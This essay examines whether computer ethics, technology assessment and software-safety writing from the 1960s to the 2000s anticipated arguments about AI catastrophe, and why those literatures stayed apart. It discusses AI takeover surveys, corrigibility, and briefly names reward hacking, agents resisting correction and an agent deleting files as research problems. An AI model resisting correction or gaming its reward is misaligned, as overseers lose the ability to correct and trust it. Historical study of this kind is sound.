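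LaChat's ten pages contain only about ten scattered sentences on danger to people. He mentioned the fear that our creation might eclipse us, and warned that if we produced a Frankenstein's monster, it would be too late to prepare. Near the end, he suggested that AI might be the next stage of evolution and that we might eclipse ourselves with our inventions, adding, "Either way, I am excited."

LaChat's discussion of Asimov's laws is more useful. He asked what a robot should do if it could save one person only by injuring another, and how long it should spend calculating the consequences before acting. He also suggested that a sophisticated AI might "take no programming at all" and choose its own rules by trial and error. If so, nobody could simply give it the aim of serving human beings, as Good had recommended. LaChat did not draw this conclusion. He was interested in whether a machine could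 make moral decisions, and compared the problem to bringing up children.

### Evidence for both sides

| Work | Is the system AI? | Does the harm come from its objective? | Is the harm global? | Does the author join all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | only on the widest definition | for hidden values, if they count as an objective | only in the passage on nuclear weapons | no |
| Rosenberg | yes | only in the novels | only in the novels and possibly missile defence | only when describing the novels |
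| LaChat | yes | no | hinted at | no |

None of the three makes an argument of his own that meets the strict definition. Moor's account of hidden values arguably meets the middle definition. The simulator did what its programmers had written but still left the operators unprepared. A more capable machine could also do harm through choices that its specification left open.

This result supports Yudkowsky's defenders. Computer ethics was defined broadly enough to cover AI catastrophe, but writers in the field usually gave it only a few sentences at a time. Neither the taboo among AI researchers nor unfamiliar vocabulary explains this, because these writers could have raised the danger in any words they liked. More searching would probably find other short passages, but the field's histories and anthologies would likely mention a major work.

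His critics can point to the works cited in computer ethics. Rosenberg cited Weizenbaum, Winner and Parnas. Fetzer cited Borning, and historians of the field started with Wiener. A scholar who started with computer ethics in 2006 could have found most of the better sources by following citations back a step or two, even though the field had added little to their arguments about catastrophe.

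## Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the official study of a technology's likely effects, before it comes into use or while it spreads. Unlike computer ethics, it usually has a client, such as a government with a decision to make. In the United States, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Its board included six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties.

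The Office of Technology Assessment had the job of looking ahead, so it might be expected to have noticed the danger of intelligent machines. Soon after Congress created the Office, AI researchers tried to assess their own field's effects on society.

### Asking the experts in 1973

In 1973, the main international conference on AI held three sessions on the field's funding, applications and impact. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presented one of the first systematic forecasts. Its four authors worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and at the Stanford Research Institute.

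They first divided AI into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in each. They then asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and go on sale, and whether its applications and their consequences were possible and desirable.

For this second part they used the Delphi method. Typically, experts answer a questionnaire separately, read a summary of everybody's answers, and answer again. An expert who guessed 2010 when most guessed 1985 can move closer to the others or explain why the others are wrong. The method keeps a famous or talkative expert from dominating the group, but it also tends to produce agreement, which may be a disadvantage when only a few people have noticed a danger.

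In their abstract, Firschein and colleagues wrote that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, but that computers were becoming more influential in human affairs. They did not mention any large-scale danger. Their method would not easily have revealed one, because it started from products. An expert can judge whether an automatic tutor is desirable without considering what would happen if machines took over most decisions.

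After the Lake Como conference, Michie sent 67 computer scientists a questionnaire that included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973), published in *Nature*, reported some of the results. About half of those who answered the question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

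Michie did not report how many people answered this question, and "substantial" is vague. Most of the respondents also expected AI to enrich human culture. Even so, roughly half of those who answered thought that machines might well take over, when hardly any AI researcher was writing about it. This supports Yudkowsky's idea of a taboo, since people who did not publish this view were willing to say so in a survey.

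The same poll asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that a table printed by Firschein and colleagues appears to come from this poll. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who used that table, 27% of respondents expected such computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. He knew of no other expert survey on the question conducted before 2005.

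In the same article, Michie explained how the Como group thought people might lose control. Cities would connect the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks. These networks would later gain the ability to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of research on robots for space and the oceans. People would then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group's remedies included auditing programs and writing other programs to teach people how to use them.

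This is a plausible account of how dependence might grow, but the group did not specify the networks' goals, and an audit for mistakes might not reveal a badly chosen one.

### A system whose first real test is a war

The Office of Technology Assessment's most relevant report, *SDI* (1988), was about missile defence. Congress had asked the Office to judge whether President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, including its software, was feasible. The report was the public version of a secret study finished the previous August. Its advisers included Garwin, managers from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, and Parnas, who had resigned from the Initiative's own panel over the software.

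The Office found that people might never be able to determine how dependable the software was. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network became dependable only after engineers had used and modified them extensively. A missile defence would not get that kind of use before its first, and presumably only, war. Borning had already raised this difficulty.

The Office judged that there was a "significant probability" of a catastrophic failure on that occasion. It gave no number, saying only that it meant a probability "large enough to take seriously". It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. A defence that should have destroyed 1,000 warheads would then destroy at most 100.

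A number would have been hard to justify without trials under the relevant conditions. The newspapers were less careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported in April that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The same paper's *The World* (1988) said in June only that the software "might fail".

The Office also found no good model for developing such software. The United States had experience only with defences that attack warheads near the end of their flight. Hitting missiles just after launch would make the software more complex, and hitting warheads in mid-flight would probably make it more complex than any existing software. Engineers would need to change it repeatedly as the threat changed, and each change could introduce a new way to fail.

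The missile-defence organisation replied that the problems were manageable and adequate testing was possible. It pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other systems without complete testing, including the Minuteman missile and the navy's Aegis ship defence. This is a fair objection to requiring complete tests of every system. But the Office thought Aegis differed significantly from a full missile defence, and the United States had never used Minuteman missiles in a war, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform in one.

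An Aegis cruiser was soon involved in the Iranian airliner incident that Rosenberg uses as an example. The navy's investigators mainly blamed the crew's misreading of the information, not the equipment. This finding fits Leveson's argument better than the Office's.

Some conservatives distrusted the whole study. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* accused at least one of the Office's divisions of putting the goal of discrediting missile defence ahead of objective analysis, and its staff of releasing secrets. But the panel was mixed, and staff from the missile-defence organisation had helped revise the public version. An accusation about motives also doesn't show that the judgment about software was wrong.

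### Harm from a defence that works

The Office worried mostly about systems that fail to perform. Two passages in the summary come closer to addressing what a machine might do while working properly.

One report describes a tactic called "adaptive preferential defence", in which computers decide during the battle which places to protect. They first defend valuable targets facing only one warhead, then those facing two, and so on. In the Office's example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

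1. If the computers assign interceptors at random, each warhead has a 1/2 chance of getting through. About 250 of the targets with one warhead survive, but only 1/8 of those with three, or about 62. The total is about 312.
2. If the computers defend the easiest targets first, they use 500 interceptors to save all the targets with one warhead. With the other 500, they can save 166 of the rest. The total is 666.

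The tactic more than doubles the number of targets saved, but does so by abandoning 334 others. The result also depends on what the program counts. A command post with three warheads approaching would be defended only after 500 missile silos with one each, unless the rule accounted for the post's greater importance. In discussing the tactic, the Office asked whether sensors could tell warheads from decoys and how the Soviet Union might respond, but did not raise the possibility that the rule might be carried out perfectly and still protect the wrong targets.

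In the other passage, the Office considered what would happen if both superpowers had such defences in space. Each side's weapons could destroy the other's, so each might have a strong reason to strike first. The missile-defence organisation had not seriously studied this situation. The danger gets worse if the technology works, but it comes from the choices of two governments rather than from a machine's objective.

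### Reports on AI itself

The Office of Technology Assessment asked more ordinary questions about AI. Its 1984 report *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* dealt with employment, education and the workplace. *Information Technology R&D*, a 1985 report on research policy, included AI as one of four case studies. These were sensible subjects because Congress had to make decisions about jobs and research money, but they gave people little reason to ask about human extinction.

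The state of AI research probably mattered too. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. An analyst who asked AI researchers what to expect would have heard about programs that configured computer orders, and would have had little reason to raise the older question of an AI takeover.

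The Office therefore wrote about catastrophic failure and about AI, but in separate reports for different purposes. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1985) covered the field's military, economic, cultural and political effects in one book, with contributions from AI researchers such as Nils Nilsson and Roger Schank. A broad list of effects is useful, but it doesn't by itself explain how a machine's objective could cause a catastrophe.

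### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why technology assessment is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive because much else has come to depend on the technology. This problem is now called the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma.

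Cars are a simple example. In 1900 a city could have restricted them with little disruption, but few people could have predicted smog or distant suburbs. By 1970 the problems were obvious, but millions of people had bought houses that they could reach only by car.

Missile defence could have gone the same way. Its supporters wanted to decide on a first phase while they only partly understood the later ones. The Office wrote that committing on those terms would be rational only for someone who believed that the remaining technical problems would be solved, that a defence which became less effective as Soviet missiles improved was still worth having, or that the Soviet Union would agree to reduce its missiles. A government that had already paid for the first phase would also find it harder to stop.

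People who argue for early work on AI risk use the second half of the dilemma. If nobody can correct a superintelligence once it exists, they say, researchers have to solve the problem beforehand. Let c be the cost of a precaution now, C the cost of the harm later, and p the probability that the harm would occur and that the precaution would prevent it. Taking the precaution is worthwhile if:

p × C > c

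A $1 million precaution against a $100 million harm is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is more than 1%. Human extinction would be so large a harm that even a tiny probability seems to be enough to justify a precaution.

If people can't foresee how a new technology will do harm, they can't easily tell which precautions would prevent it, and may spend money on the wrong ones. Yudkowsky reported this objection, that early work would be premature. The Office of Technology Assessment's judgment on missile defence shows that the objection doesn't always hold. Nobody could predict the particular error that would disable the system, but analysts could see years in advance that its software would face conditions nobody had tested.

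Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He thought people should favour decisions they could reverse, look for mistakes early, and make sure mistakes were easy to correct. His advice resembles Weizenbaum's warning about irreversible side effects, but it is more practical because it applies even when nobody knows what the side effects will be.

He called decisions of this kind "corrigible", a word that AI researchers later used for machines that accept correction. The shared word is not evidence that they took the idea from him, and the ideas differ. In his examples, a technology is hard to change because people have invested money in it and built their lives around it. He did not consider a technology that would itself try to prevent the change. His book anticipates, in Merton's sense, the argument for acting early, but not the reason a superintelligence might be impossible to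 correct.

### Assessment by the four tests

| Work | Is the system AI? | Does the harm come from its objective? | Is the harm global? | Does the author join all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firschein and colleagues | yes | not in the abstract | not in the abstract | not in the abstract |
| Michie's poll | yes | no | yes, for a takeover | no |
| Office of Technology Assessment on missile defence | only on the widest definition | no | possibly | no |
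| Collingridge | no | no | possibly | no |

None of these works meets the strict definition, and none clearly meets the middle one. The rule for choosing targets could have led to an argument about wrong objectives, but the Office used it to show how a small defence might save more. Its report is a major work on dangerous software, so it counts under the broad definition.

### What a search in 2006 would have found

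The missile-defence report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an office of Congress, would have been easy to obtain in 2006 but hard to come across by accident. A library record for the summary volume classes it as a government document, lists the Office rather than a person as the author, and includes a shipping list number of the kind the government used when it sent publications to libraries. Princeton University now offers *SDI* online, chapter by chapter. But a database of journal articles would normally omit it, and a title search for "artificial intelligence" would not find it anywhere.

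The forecast by Firschein and colleagues had "artificial intelligence" and "society" in its title, so the same search would have found it in any index that covered conference proceedings. They also reached a wider audience with *Intelligent machines are on the way*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974). A reader following citations would have been less likely to find the conference paper. In May 2016, the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery listed one citation of it. The library's coverage is incomplete, but the figure suggests that few later computer scientists cited the paper.

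Michie's poll, by contrast, appeared in one of the best-known scientific journals, so a search limited to journals would have covered it. But the article's title contains neither "takeover" nor "risk", and the result takes up one sentence near the end of a technical discussion of robots, chess and chemistry. To find it, a searcher would have needed the full text or a good reason to read to the last page.

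## Why these literatures did not meet

Two groups of researchers can each publish half of an argument without anybody drawing the conclusion, because nobody has read both halves. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called such a conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge".

His best-known example is Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Swanson compared articles on the disease with articles on fish oil:

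1. Researchers who studied Raynaud's patients had found that their blood was often unusually thick, and that its platelets, which help it clot, stuck together too easily.
2. Researchers who studied diet had found that fish oil made blood thinner and its platelets less sticky.
3. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

The two sets of articles did not cite each other. A doctor who looked up the disease would have found nothing about fish oil and had no reason to search for it.

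Writing on dangerous machines was similarly divided. Leveson and the control engineers showed how a machine can meet its specification and still do harm, but did not consider machines that people can't stop. Good and Vinge explained why people might be unable to stop a very intelligent machine, but not how it would come to have a harmful goal. Together, these ideas make up most of the argument for AI catastrophe.

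The comparison has limits. Doctors could test Swanson's idea by giving patients fish oil, but nobody in 2006 could run a similar test on a superintelligence. Wiener had also already put the halves together, in a paragraph in 1960. Yudkowsky did it again in 2006, apparently without using the engineers' work. The separation therefore didn't prevent him from making the argument, but it may have kept him from some of the best evidence for it.

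### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky cited

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists 104 references, none of them by Wiener, Weizenbaum, Perrow, Leveson, Borning or Parnas. The August 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" lists 36, also none by these six. He could have added some before the paper was published in a book in 2008. A missing reference also doesn't prove that Bostrom or Yudkowsky had never read a work.

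Bostrom and Yudkowsky both used work on subjects other than AI when it helped them. Bostrom cited research on how people perceive risk, a book on traffic safety, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. Yudkowsky cited evolutionary biologists, psychologists, a history of the atomic bomb, and the film *The Matrix*.

Some of the missing authors would also have helped. Bostrom wrote that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war. He gave no source, although Borning had published a long article on how such a war could happen. Bostrom also thought responsible engineering could in principle prevent an accident with self-replicating nanorobots from destroying humanity, though he conceded that circumstances might not allow that much safety. Perrow had given a more basic reason for doubt, which was that safeguards can themselves cause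 accidents.

Yudkowsky also came close to the engineers' subject. He pointed out that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal predated Chernobyl and the birth defects caused by thalidomide. He thought that if AI were first proposed in 2006, people would want to know exactly how its developers were managing the risks. He also mentioned the Y2K problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits could not handle the year 2000, as a case of designers failing to foresee a later requirement. Leveson had been writing about flawed requirements for two decades, but Yudkowsky cited no work on software safety.

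The two lists have only five works in common: an article by Bostrom, two books by Moravec, Vinge's essay and a book on nanotechnology by Eric Drexler. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 104 works he cites, and the economist Robin Hanson another eight. This is normal in a new subject, where few other people have written anything, but a reader who follows citations within such a small circle is unlikely to reach an article on radiation machines.

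At least one work that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky cited would have been easy to find. *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence*, a 2001 journal article by Perri 6, appears in a later LessWrong reading list, *ai risk bibliography draft*. Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper in the same year, so he could easily have missed it, but Yudkowsky had another five years to find it. The title suggests an article about regulation rather than extinction, so Yudkowsky may have found it and decided not to use it.

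### Which words would have found which works

The table shows which of the older works would have turned up in a few obvious title searches of a database that covered them.

| Word or phrase in the title | Works |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | Good (1962), Firschein and colleagues, LaChat, Rosenberg |
| robot, robots or robotics | Versenyi, Clarke, Weld and Etzioni |
| machine or machines | Good (1965), Michie, Turney |
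| automation | Wiener, Bainbridge |
| computer or computers | Good (1970), Weizenbaum, Moor, Borning |
| nuclear war | Borning |
| software safety | Leveson |
| accident or accidents | Perrow, Leveson and Turner |
| risk | Perrow, whose subtitle is *Living with High-Risk Technologies* |
| catastrophe or extinction | none of these |

The most natural search, for "artificial intelligence", gives the least useful results. It finds four works, none of which contains the argument that an AI could do global harm by pursuing the wrong objective. It misses Wiener's article, which does. Anyone looking for that article by title had to search for "automation" and then pick it out from a great many works on factories and offices.

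Adding a word for the danger would have made the search worse. These papers used the words "consequences", "repercussions" and "impact", so a search that also required "catastrophe" or "extinction" would have found none of them. A search of full texts would have had better recall but much lower precision.

Following citations sometimes worked better than searching by keyword. For example, a searcher could get from Borning's article to the other critics of military computing. But the searcher needed a reason to start with writing on nuclear war, and by 2006 even Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had moved on to privacy.

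Keywords can't explain why Weizenbaum is missing, because anyone who asked an older AI researcher for books on the dangers of AI would probably have heard about his bestseller.

### Old problems in a new agenda

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned broad worries about AI into five research problems, each of which resembles a point in the older literature.

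| Problem | What it means | Similar older point |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | a system damages something its goal doesn't mention | Weld and Etzioni's agent deletes files to free up disk space |
| Reward hacking | a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted | Obermayer and Muckler note that an unstable system can be "optimum" |
| Scalable oversight | people can't afford to check everything a system does | Bainbridge's operator can't check a computer's decisions in real time |
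| Safe exploration | a system has to try new actions without doing harm | Wiener's machines can't learn from real nuclear wars |
| Distributional shift | conditions differ from those in training | the warning system at Thule detects the rising moon |

Such parallels are easy to find once somebody has stated the five problems clearly, which is why Merton distrusted the search for forerunners. The match is good for side effects and oversight but loose for exploration, since Wiener was explaining why programmers would have to use war games and did not propose a way to learn safely. Still, a researcher in 2006 could have found in these older works several of the problems that others took up ten years later.

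Other researchers drew directly on the engineers' work. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI. These lessons were more useful than they had been in 2006, when few people had an AI system whose accidents were worth studying, because companies and governments were now using AI in products and services, where engineers could study accidents.

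### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that AI safety as a whole continues the older work of making technology safe. They objected to defining the field by existential risk, partly because this could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science. They looked for titles, abstracts and keywords that contained:

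- a term for AI, such as "machine learning";
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a term for some stage in a system's life, such as its design, training or removal.

The search found 2,666 distinct papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems* and Ng and Russell's paper on inferring rewards, added another 117. The reviewers then read titles and abstracts, and later full texts, and rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow field. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

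Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in a system's training data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included theoretical work on agents that resist correction and a few papers on existential risk. They concluded that the field is much broader than its reputation, and that its concerns closely resemble those of aviation and nuclear safety.

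The first conclusion is well supported for peer-reviewed papers, but the proportions depend heavily on the search terms. "Robust" is a standard statistical term for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noise and outliers. The review also left out most preprints and all forum discussions, including those on LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged both omissions.

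Their second conclusion is about resemblance, which is not evidence of influence. Someone who designs a program to cope with wrong labels may never have read anything about aircraft. Skinner warned historians against inferring influence from resemblance.

The review also shows how hard it is to search outside a field. Every paper from the databases had to contain a term for AI, so the search could find Leveson's work on radiation machines or reactors only if she used one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cited her separately, as background, but did not cite Wiener, Weizenbaum, Perrow, Borning or Parnas. They included Weld and Etzioni's technical paper on the planner, but grouped it with "purely philosophical" research and cited it for the theorised risks of artificial general intelligence.

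### How far apart safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gave a much shorter history, writing that the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". To support this, they cited a 2014 book and a 2015 talk by Bostrom, and a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their references include nothing by Good or by any of the six authors missing from the earlier lists. They also traced the five problems of 2016 to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, linking negative side effects, for example, to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment.

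One study mainly examined the division between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias and discrimination. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to reject irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

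They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They reported that 83.1% of these links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the two groups is counted in each group's figure but only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the two lower percentages imply about 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors, so the overall share is 491 out of 591, or 83.1%.

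This calculation has no category for mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left them out or assigned each to one side. Because 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records, the 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation.

Some of their other results are also weaker than they look:

- The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.
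- A safety author and an ethics author were within five links of each other in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% for random labels. But two ethics authors were that close in only 15.0% of cases, so ethics authors were also far from each other.

The study is good evidence that people in the two groups write together less often than chance would predict. It doesn't show whether they read each other, because co-authorship is not the same as citation, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledged. Swanson's example depended on citations.

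Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists matched 90.67% of 75 safety papers and 80% of 75 ethics papers in a test. But the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so recall is probably lower for papers by people who use other words. They also told the language model to reject "traditional software engineering topics not specific to AI". That is sensible for studying current AI research, but it would have excluded nearly everything Leveson wrote before 2006.

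### Different subjects or a bad search

The older literatures may have stayed apart because they covered different subjects, not because anyone searched badly. A researcher asking whether a superintelligence will destroy humanity has no obvious need for a book about a power plant.

The present division between safety and ethics researchers gives this explanation some support, because the two groups know about each other. Roytburg and Miller report that critics of safety research think its focus on existential risk takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research complain that engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice into a change to a model. Researchers who disagree about what matters may avoid working together even if they have read each other's work.

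But a difference in subject can't be the whole explanation for the older works. The literatures on Raynaud's disease and fish oil also had different subjects, yet the connection between them mattered because both dealt with the condition of the blood. Leveson and Yudkowsky both wrote about machines that do harm by doing what their designers specified. Yudkowsky cited evolutionary biologists, so he had no reason to leave out an engineer like Leveson just because she wrote about reactors.

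The explanation fits some of the six missing authors better than others. It fits Weizenbaum well, since he mainly objected to giving computers certain tasks at all, and Perrow fairly well, since he did not write about a machine's objective. Parnas also addressed a different problem, arguing that missile-defence software would be untrustworthy. The explanation fits Leveson and Borning less well, because they had already supported in detail points that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later made. It does not fit Wiener, whose 1960 article was about the same danger.

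With a better search in 2006, he would probably have found a second exception to list with Russell and Norvig's textbook in his footnote, and some engineering evidence for his argument about objectives, but he would not have found a book about AI catastrophe by any of these six authors.

He might have reached the engineering evidence through Weld and Etzioni's paper, which cited Leveson, but neither he nor Bostrom cited that paper.
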